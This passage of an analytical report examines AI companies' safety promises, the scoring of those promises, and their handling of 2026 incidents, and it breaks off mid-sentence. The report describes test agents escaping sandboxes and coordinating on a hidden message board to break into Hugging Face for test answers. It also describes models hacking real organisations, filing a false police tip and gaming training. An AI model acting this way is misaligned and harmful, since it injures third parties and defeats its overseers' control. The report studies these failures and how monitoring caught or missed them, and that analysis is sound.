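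Companies argue for waiting on the same grounds Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge to pause, that slowing down alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Anthropic adds that a pause by one company would change who leads without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may also break antitrust law, and Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need government support.

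A company in the middle row of the table, where either outcome is stable, would be truthful in saying "We will if they will." A company with no intention of slowing down could say the same, because the condition may never be met. The value of these statements depends partly on which game the companies are playing. In an assurance game, even non-binding statements can help, since each company only needs to believe that the others will act.

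Anthropic's own account suggests a harder game, in which training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and whoever quietly continues while the others pause could inherit the lead. Suppose that lead is worth 4. A company that keeps the agreement then loses 5, with 1 from the slowdown and 4 from giving up the lead, while the expected loss from cheating is still 2. Every company would cheat even if all the others kept their word. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) uses the standard name for this situation. Statements of goodwill don't change the outcome, and companies would keep the agreement only if the chance of exposure exceeded 50 per cent. Verifying a slowdown therefore has to be much more reliable than checking for an emergency plan.

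Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his argument that if one company stops, it becomes easier for the others to stop, and that the danger is great enough to make stopping alone rational. The version of the model in which a company loses less by complying as more of its rivals comply shows how one company could lead the others to stop. If each company has three rivals and the chance of exposure is 25 per cent, one company stopping is enough to bring in the rest, because it makes up a third of each remaining company's rivals. At 20 per cent, the others would not follow. Irving concedes that his conclusion depends on how great the danger is. Mowshowitz did not yet agree with it, but he was less confident in his disagreement than he had been two weeks earlier.

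Critics also dispute the premise about China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It is unclear, for instance, how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Even if the premise is sound, it only rules out slowing down by more than the lead. A company six months ahead could spend two months on safety and still lead.

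Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's warnings in June could look to sceptics like a business strategy that drew regulators' attention to the frontier while the company kept racing towards it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the attack on commercial races but noted that Amodei's company was winning this one and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the leading companies. Sacks was in effect asking the companies to show they were sincere by giving something up. But their motives matter less than whether anyone can check what they do, because unverified promises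 are unreliable and verification is useful whatever the motive.

Companies could also start without an agreement. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that in theory they could slow down at any time, and reports Altman's view that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. His view weakens the legal argument for delay, at least for measures a company can take by itself.

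A joint slowdown still lacks a trigger. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who adjudicates, but its conditional promise specifies none of these. On 8 December, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that the two companies were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed about how to measure that improvement and when to slow down. Sharing the data is still useful because neither company can respond to the other's pace without knowing it.

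### When companies pay anyway

Companies sometimes do expensive things before anyone makes them, and the incentive account would be too cynical if it implied otherwise. Anthropic's six-week release delay came before any agreement with its rivals. OpenAI paused its own model training after the July break-ins, as Axios reported, and shut away the research prototype involved. It also postponed its stock market listing because, Altman said, it had too much safety work to do. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. The disclosure prompted the US government to act as a gatekeeper for new models, which was inconvenient for Anthropic because it sells them.

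These cases differ in how much they count against the model. When OpenAI paused training, it had little left to hide. Nolan reports that Hugging Face, one of the companies OpenAI's agents attacked, had independently detected the intrusion and reported it to the police. The model predicts action when exposure is certain. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way because no outsider had caught the company breaking a promise, although its chief executive's September essay and Sacks's dare had made inaction more embarrassing. The April disclosure is even harder to explain, since Anthropic could probably have said less.

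The model also doesn't easily explain why companies in the same market behave so differently. NVIDIA, for example, promised regular safety drills, while most of its peers did not. Part of the reason may be that a company's decisions involve many people. Some of them can make it harder for the company to do nothing, even when no regulator is watching. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed "Pacing the Frontier," and the September statements came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI.

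Adding their convictions to the model, by counting angry or departing staff as part of the loss, would make it able to explain anything. Whenever a company did something expensive, an economist could say that the hidden loss must have been large. To test the model fairly, researchers would have to estimate the costs and the chance of exposure beforehand, then see which companies acted. The strongest evidence against it would be an expensive precaution that a company took long before any incident and never advertised, but outsiders would rarely hear of one.

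## How far AI companies have kept their promises

If companies act mainly when outsiders would notice, they should more often keep the promises that outsiders can check. The first large set of promises that can be used to test this is the eight voluntary commitments the White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

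The commitments ranged from protecting model weights to supporting research on climate change, but the document was only three pages long. It didn't define what would count as keeping the commitments, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text of the eight commitments. It uses only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

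The companies promised to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", which is a way to catch employees who might steal a model, and to match the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. To assess this promise from documents, the researchers used the criterion that the company runs such a programme for its models or AI services. They searched each company's publications by hand and with an AI search tool. Two of them then scored the company separately, each giving a source and a quotation, and all four discussed any disagreement.

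Only Anthropic's documents earned the point, even though the criterion is easier to meet than the promise, since it omits the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme. Nvidia and Salesforce offer insider-threat services to their customers, but neither made clear that it protects its own AI in this way, so neither earned the point.

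The average score across all 30 indicators was about 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments varied widely.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
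| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models (attack them in search of dangers) | 35% |
| Address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

The top score is inflated. Nine of the 16 companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The other seven averaged 84 per cent, which would still put this commitment first.

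Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, and none scored full marks. These figures include a zero for Palantir, a data-analysis company. In the detailed scores in their revised paper, Wang and colleagues instead give Palantir full marks by default because it doesn't develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23 per cent and lowers the number of zeros to ten. Either way, this is the worst result of the eight.

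### What the scores can and can't show

Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company that scored zero on a commitment may therefore have acted on it without saying so, as with SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks. Companies are quite likely to stay silent about security measures, since they may not want thieves to know how they guard their models.

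Suppose that half of the 16 companies have an insider threat programme and that one in five of those describes it publicly. Finding no public description would then lower the chance that a given company has a programme only from 50 to about 44 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why 17 per cent is better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security. Wang and colleagues fairly reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so others could probably disclose as much without helping a thief.

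The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its promises, because the researchers credited steps in the right direction even if the company was doing something else that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were strict on other indicators. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. A $2 million fund for AI education from Microsoft and OpenAI did not qualify because its description covered AI's capabilities but not its limitations or impact. The two scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and they attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

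Good documentation can also hide rushed testing. *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published by the news outlet Transformer a year after the first companies signed, cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI nevertheless scored 100 per cent for red-teaming, largely on the documentation of a later model, o1, so the score and the Post's report could both be accurate.

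Careful readers can disagree about what a company's policy covers. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, whose evidence extends a few months later, gave OpenAI full marks because it had expanded the bounty to include model issues. Stein-Perlman also thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, because the wording was so loose that even a bounty with large exclusions arguably complied.

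The promises were also loose about which models they covered. The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model then released. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The researchers instead scored each company on its main model at the end of 2024. A July signatory that never released a model more powerful than GPT-4 could therefore score badly without having broken its promises.

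It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The July signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September signatories 42.5 per cent, but the researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 per cent and all other companies 39 per cent. Membership itself earned two of the 30 points, which explains only about 7 percentage points of the 35-point gap. The studies of the chemical industry could compare members with non-members over several years. For the AI commitments, there are no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that didn't sign, so even a perfect score might reflect what a company would have done anyway.

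### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check on one point, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology. Anthropic's policy was already eight months old when the company signed, while Meta's framework and xAI's first draft date from the month of the deadline. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, announced that companies had fallen short of their Seoul promises, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) in the Journal of Cyber Policy.

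METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework. Six have not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The other two are IBM, which has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the original 16 signatories have published. The UK and Republic of Korea governments added the four later signatories to their list three days before the deadline. Of these, Magic and NVIDIA have published, and 01.AI and Minimax have not.

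The most recent dated check covers only some of these companies. Using evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework, almost 16 months after the deadline. A need for secrecy cannot explain this, as it could for insider threat programmes, because the companies had promised to publish their frameworks.

If companies are judged only on whether they keep their promises, a company can have a clean record by promising nothing. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai all lack a published framework, but only Mistral and Z.ai count as failures, because they signed a commitment to publish one and the other two did not.

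### Which promises companies kept best

The White House scores are highest where a company only had to join a group or describe its product. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. All 16 also joined a forum on safety standards, which each could do by belonging to a consortium run by the US government. Fifteen listed improper uses of their products.

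Only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. They were also the only ones whose red-teaming covered every listed danger. Microsoft's published testing framework left out one of those dangers, a model's ability to copy itself. Meta told Transformer that it didn't test specifically for self-replication but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be a precursor.

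This seems to match what the incentive account predicts, but a study that relies on public documents will tend to find that companies kept their public promises best, whatever they did in private. A fairer test uses only promises that a company can hardly keep without outsiders knowing. Running a bug bounty is one, since people must know about it to report anything. Bug bounties scored just 34 per cent, and eight companies scored zero. Publishing the framework promised at Seoul is another, and two-fifths of the signatories failed to publish a proper one.

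Visibility alone is therefore not enough to make companies keep a promise. They seem to keep visible promises most reliably when doing so creates no further work. Joining a forum requires very little of a company afterwards, whereas a bounty invites outsiders to find faults that the company must then fix, and a framework gives critics a text they can quote against it.

Sharing information about risks with competitors falls somewhere in between. After Wang and colleagues' cut-off date, members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had done so, but according to the Future of Life Institute it didn't disclose which firms had shared anything or what kinds of incident were involved. This suggests progress, but outsiders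 can't tell how many members have shared information.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* assesses companies' safety practices more broadly, whether or not the companies promised them. The institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators until 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The experts chose their own weights within each area, and not all of them graded every area.

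No company earned an overall grade above C+. The table shows each company's grade, its record on the Seoul promise, and its answer to the survey question about emergency response.

| Company | Overall grade | Seoul commitments | Answer on emergency response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Signed, framework published | Pointed to documents |
| OpenAI | C | Signed, framework published | Described its arrangements in prose |
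| Google DeepMind | C | Signed, framework published | No answer published |
| Meta | D+ | Signed, framework published | No answer published |
| Z.ai | D− | Signed, no framework | Ticked all five elements |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Not signed | Did not return the survey |
| xAI | F | Signed, framework published | Did not return the survey |
| DeepSeek | F | Not signed | Did not return the survey |
| Mistral | F | Signed, no framework | Did not return the survey |

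These letter grades are inexact. The institute lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The grades also partly reflect what the institute wants from companies. It campaigns for stricter rules, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company filled in the institute's survey. A company could keep every promise and still lose marks on both. The institute reduces this problem by leaving the grading to outside experts, although one of the seven, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that advocates AI regulation.

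The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. This finding depends less on opinion, because readers can compare the texts. The best documented cases are Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses about their rivals. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also backslid.

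None of this counts as breaking a promise in the narrow sense, because a company only has to comply with the current version of its framework. The White House study avoids this problem by measuring every company against a fixed text from 2023. A fair record of how well companies follow their own frameworks would have to measure each company against the strictest version it had published as well as the latest.

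### The answers on emergency response

The survey's question on emergency response is the most direct attempt so far to find out whether companies have a working contingency plan. The survey asked companies which of the five elements on the institute's checklist they had in place. These elements include a tested 12-hour rollback and round-the-clock government contacts. Five companies returned the survey, but only three have a published answer to this question.

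Z.ai ticked every box. OpenAI wrote a description instead of ticking any. It told the institute that it can roll back models worldwide and restrict what they can do, and that it has formal response plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff. This covers most of the written plan and the basic ability to roll back and restrict a model. As evidence, OpenAI cited its GPT-4o rollback, which had missed the 12-hour limit and was about a year old when the institute sent out the survey. OpenAI didn't mention a drill or 24-hour government contacts. Answering another question, it confirmed that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside authority if a model exceeded OpenAI's own limit for unacceptable risk.

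Anthropic referred the institute to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its Frontier Compliance Framework and its transparency website. According to the institute's summary, the compliance framework has staff notify an AI Incident Commander, assemble a team of experts and report to the authorities within legal deadlines. These steps amount to an emergency plan, but the summary doesn't mention drills or a tested rollback. Because Anthropic responded with a list of documents, readers have to work out which boxes it would have ticked.

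Taken at face value, these answers would make Z.ai the best prepared of the nine companies. But Z.ai has no published safety framework and received an F for governance, which is reason to doubt how much such answers show about preparedness. The institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful".

A tick is still some evidence that a company has a tested rollback. Suppose half of all companies have one. Of these, 90 per cent tick the box, and 40 per cent of the others tick it too because nobody will check. A tick then raises the chance that a company has a tested rollback from 50 to 69 per cent. Suppose the institute also asked for the test log, and only 5 per cent of companies without a tested rollback then ticked the box. The chance would rise to 95 per cent, so the check would add more than the unchecked tick did.

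Z.ai's ticks are easier to disprove than OpenAI's prose. A former employee could contradict Z.ai's claim to have held a full live drill within the past 12 months, but it would be much harder to contradict OpenAI's statement that it continues to refine its response capabilities. Z.ai's claims are also somewhat plausible, though the supporting evidence also comes from Z.ai. It reports that its safety centre has more than ten technical staff, which is enough to share a duty roster. It also told the institute that its written policy requires it to notify a regulator about unacceptably dangerous models, which fits its claim to have government contacts.

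The missing answers should be interpreted with the same caution. Google DeepMind and Meta may have excellent plans, and their lawyers could have good reasons for not describing them in a public survey. But a company could answer the question without disclosing secrets, for example by confirming that it held a drill last year without revealing the scenario.

Self-reports also make it hard to follow a company over time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), part of the index's previous edition, listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own account. By July 2026, after xAI had failed to return the survey, the institute listed implementation as in progress. Meta's status rose from unclear to substantially implemented, in line with its survey answer. Either company may have changed its practice,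 but a change in which companies answered the survey would produce the same result.

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented every policy and safeguard its framework required, but the institute's grading sheet still described the work as in progress. The index gives reviewers no test log or inspection report to show which account is correct.

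## How prepared companies were for the incidents of 2026

Real incidents test a contingency plan harder than a survey does. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published dated accounts of several incidents. Once staff at either company realized that a model had got into somebody else's systems, they stopped the tests involved within about a day. But it took them weeks or months to realize this, because the failures began in internal tests that the companies watched less closely than their released products.

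### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models, mainly a research prototype it did not plan to release, could find and exploit security flaws. The test, ExploitGym, ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July.

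OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report give the date of each step in the response.

| Step | What happened | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | Late May: an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | No. The leaders who ran the response in early July did not know about the board |
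| First alert | 27 June: security software flagged odd activity, and staff traced it to the test | Only in part. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| First containment | 5 July: staff took the compromised server offline and revoked the agents' credentials | Briefly. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July |
| Detection of the larger attack | 19 July: a new alert | Late. Agents had entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July |
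| Decision and containment | 19–20 July: staff stopped the test and removed the agents' access | Mostly. Staff found one more version of the prototype still running on 29 July |
| Notification | 20 July: OpenAI told Hugging Face. 21 July: it told the public | Yes |
| Published review | 26 August | Yes, though outsiders examined only part of the story |

On 27 June, three weeks before it stopped the test, OpenAI had an alert and a correct explanation of it. Approved security tests usually cause false alarms, but this one caused a real incident. Staff probably found the alert less worrying because they expected agents in a hacking test to behave like hackers. A trigger based on specific behaviour, such as any contact between agents that should be working alone, would have required staff to stop the test whatever its purpose.

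The restart on 7 July restored service before staff had eliminated the threat, a mistake that Gruetzemacher warns about. Staff had closed the security holes they knew of but had not understood what the message board meant. The prototype had also gone through part of its training while the board and a route to the internet were available. Its agents found another route to the internet within about a day of the restart.

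OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion independently and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked about them. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

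Detection therefore took eight days from the break-in, while making the connection and starting containment took about one day. Detection was also the slowest step in the worked example of a faulty model, but the hours after an alert matter too when agents work quickly. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and by 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines.

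### What OpenAI's plan lacked

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It is now adding severity-graded triggers for misaligned behaviour and clarifying which teams must respond and who may stop a run, isolate a system, notify the people affected and approve a restart. O'Brien and colleagues listed most of these elements in 2023. OpenAI's plan must have lacked them for misaligned behaviour, or left them too vague for staff to use.

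The most concrete change is a 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts. The company now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within that time that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test. If the new rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, staff would have paused the test by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

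The rule still depends on someone classing the alert as severe and acting on it. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when staff don't respond, and on a tool for halting a whole category of tests at once. It evidently had no such tool in July, which may be why it took until 23 July to shut down everything that used the prototype's model family, and one leftover version ran for six more days. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it could roll back models worldwide, but it was referring to the models its customers use.

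OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The software examines a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Before the incident, OpenAI ran it on many training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these tests. The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tuned the software after learning of this incident, so the fact that it catches the same behaviour is only weak evidence that it would catch the next failure. Even if it did, the alert might not change anything, as happened in June when a warning reached the right people.

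### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

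A different kind of failure happened on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run for the Philadelphia police. The table compares how Anthropic handled the two failures.

| Step | Break-ins during hacking tests | False tip |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | January | 18 July |
| Detection | 24 July for three cases, August for a fourth: very late | By 7 October |
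| Containment | 23 July, when Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests: fast, once staff were looking | October, when Anthropic cut off live web access in internal evaluations: late |
| Notification | 27 July for the first three: fast, though one victim was hard to reach | 7 October: 81 days after the tip |
| Published review | 30 July, with a fuller one on 9 September | 9 October |

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, stopped the tests that day and had identified three incidents by Friday. It notified the affected organisations on Monday. This is a good record for the part of a contingency plan that follows detection, but the earliest incident had gone unnoticed since April. The two affected organisations Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything either.

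Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, some time after the tests. Sampling often misses rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review, or about one in 23,500, led to the three incidents. A random 1 per cent sample of transcripts would have about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of those six (1 − 0.99⁶). Even a 10 per cent sample would miss all six more often than not.

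Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July review missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, where the company later found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, this time including many from tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

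Anthropic's view of the cause also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had identified two recurring problems: the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The change matters because a company planning only for wrongly configured tests would reconnect the models once it had fixed the settings, while one planning for reckless models would also restrict what they could do.

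Anthropic had nonetheless been preparing. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large effort that spring, in which about 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. In February, staff noticed a model learning to game its training. They successfully rolled back to an earlier version, discarding three days of training, before any customer had seen the model. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. But in Anthropic's words, "What this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties.

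### The false tip and other actions on real websites

The Philadelphia tip came from a more ordinary task. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was the police site, where the model filled in the form as if it might have information about a murder. The site's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

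Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other kinds of unintended action, including working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

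That judgement seems fair for the tip, since no detective wasted a day on it, but it does not excuse the delay in telling the police. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported the department's complaint that Anthropic had not informed it for months. If the form had gone straight to an investigator, the harm would have been done long before Anthropic warned the department. A spam filter on the police site prevented that, and it was not part of Anthropic's planning.

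The incident also shows that companies can draw too narrow a lesson from a failure. After July, Anthropic required hacking tests to run without internet access by default. The model that sent the tip was doing a task that needed the web, so a rule for hacking tests would not have stopped it. Anthropic did not cut live web access for its internal evaluations generally until October, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This measure is broad and crude, but the company can apply it without working out which tests are dangerous.

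### Failures before release

The break-ins and the false tip happened during testing, which neither O'Brien and colleagues' template nor California's definition of deployment covers. Customers never saw these failures, so they could not complain about them.

For some of these tests, a company has to remove the safeguards that normally restrain a model to find out how dangerous it could be. OpenAI found afterwards that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT. Turning the safeguards back on would therefore make the test much safer, but the test would no longer measure the model's full abilities. The company has to rely on the sandbox and monitoring alone to keep the test safe.

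Anthropic admits it had largely relied on one barrier, the configuration of the test environment. If a barrier fails in one run out of 1,000, about 141 escapes would be expected over 141,000 runs. Adding a second barrier that fails just as often, and independently of the first, would reduce the expected number to 0.14, or one escape in about seven batches of that size. Real barriers are less independent, because an agent that gets past one can use what it has learned on the next. OpenAI's agents also shared what they found.

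The tests themselves made misbehaviour more likely. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and Anthropic asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable before testing begins. A contingency plan that covers internal testing could include an early trigger for closer attention when an agent has worked for a long time on a task nobody has solved.

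Responsibility is harder to assign when another organisation runs the test. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic now asks outside testers to monitor runs as they happen and end any that go beyond the permitted scope, so its plan for such an emergency depends partly on staff it does not employ.

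### OpenAI's pause in August

Press reports in August said OpenAI had paused training because a model had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, at which the company had promised to halt development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that its unreleased model Astra presented a Critical cybersecurity risk, and that the pause was the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety.

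OpenAI's own statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), confirms the pause but describes the reason more cautiously. It cites "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and gives the Hugging Face incident as a separate reason for slowing down. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

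OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. It also acted on a possibility rather than waiting for proof, as a company should when a threshold is hard to measure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

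It is less clear that the framework caused the pause. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical abilities, but its statement does not date the two-week pause, which may have begun earlier because of the break-in. Some Astra training also continued in environments that met the stricter security rules. The framework arguably allows this, since OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, yet it too stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks that summer. The two companies responded to similar incidents in much the same way despite having different written rules, so the incidents may have mattered more than the rules.

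The pause is still the best example of a developer following its framework when doing so is expensive. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her view but cautioned that nothing guaranteed either company would give itself enough time before moving on. It also listed recent departures from OpenAI, including the head of safety systems. An emergency plan relies on particular people knowing their roles, so departures like these are a good reason to hold another drill.

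### Does disclosure show that the practice works?

The companies can reasonably defend their response, because they found serious failures, published them, changed their procedures and accepted delays. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to discover three incidents of its own within three days, and Anthropic then urged other developers to search their records. Without the first disclosure, Anthropic might not have found the break-ins for months. Both companies kept publishing after the summer. Fortune counted six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September, and the White House accord followed that month.

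Critics answer that the companies decided what to disclose and when. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company was still investigating. The full account took another month. A month is not long for a complicated investigation, but other developers were running similar tests during that time and could have used the details.

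A more serious objection is that outside review was limited. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to the summary that beSpacific (2026) reposted. They said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That week includes the attack but not the sign in May, the decision in June, the containment on 5 July or the response from 19 July. Outsiders therefore have independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how its staff behaved.

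METR has proposed a stronger arrangement. The Decoder reported that it wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. These researchers would need to choose which weeks to examine, as air-accident investigators do.

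Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of good faith than OpenAI's. OpenAI had little left to hide by 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had gone public. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, because the victims it had reached had not detected the break-ins. But its first search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them, and through them the fourth break-in, while gathering material for METR to review.

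## The 2026 White House accord and the question of who checks

The prospect of outside review helped Anthropic find its fourth break-in. On 29 September 2026, six developers promised to make such review routine. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did President Trump, whose preferred term for AI gave the accord its name. The document has one page of text and one page of signatures.

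### Four layers of control

Each company promised to set up four layers of control, whose wording Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

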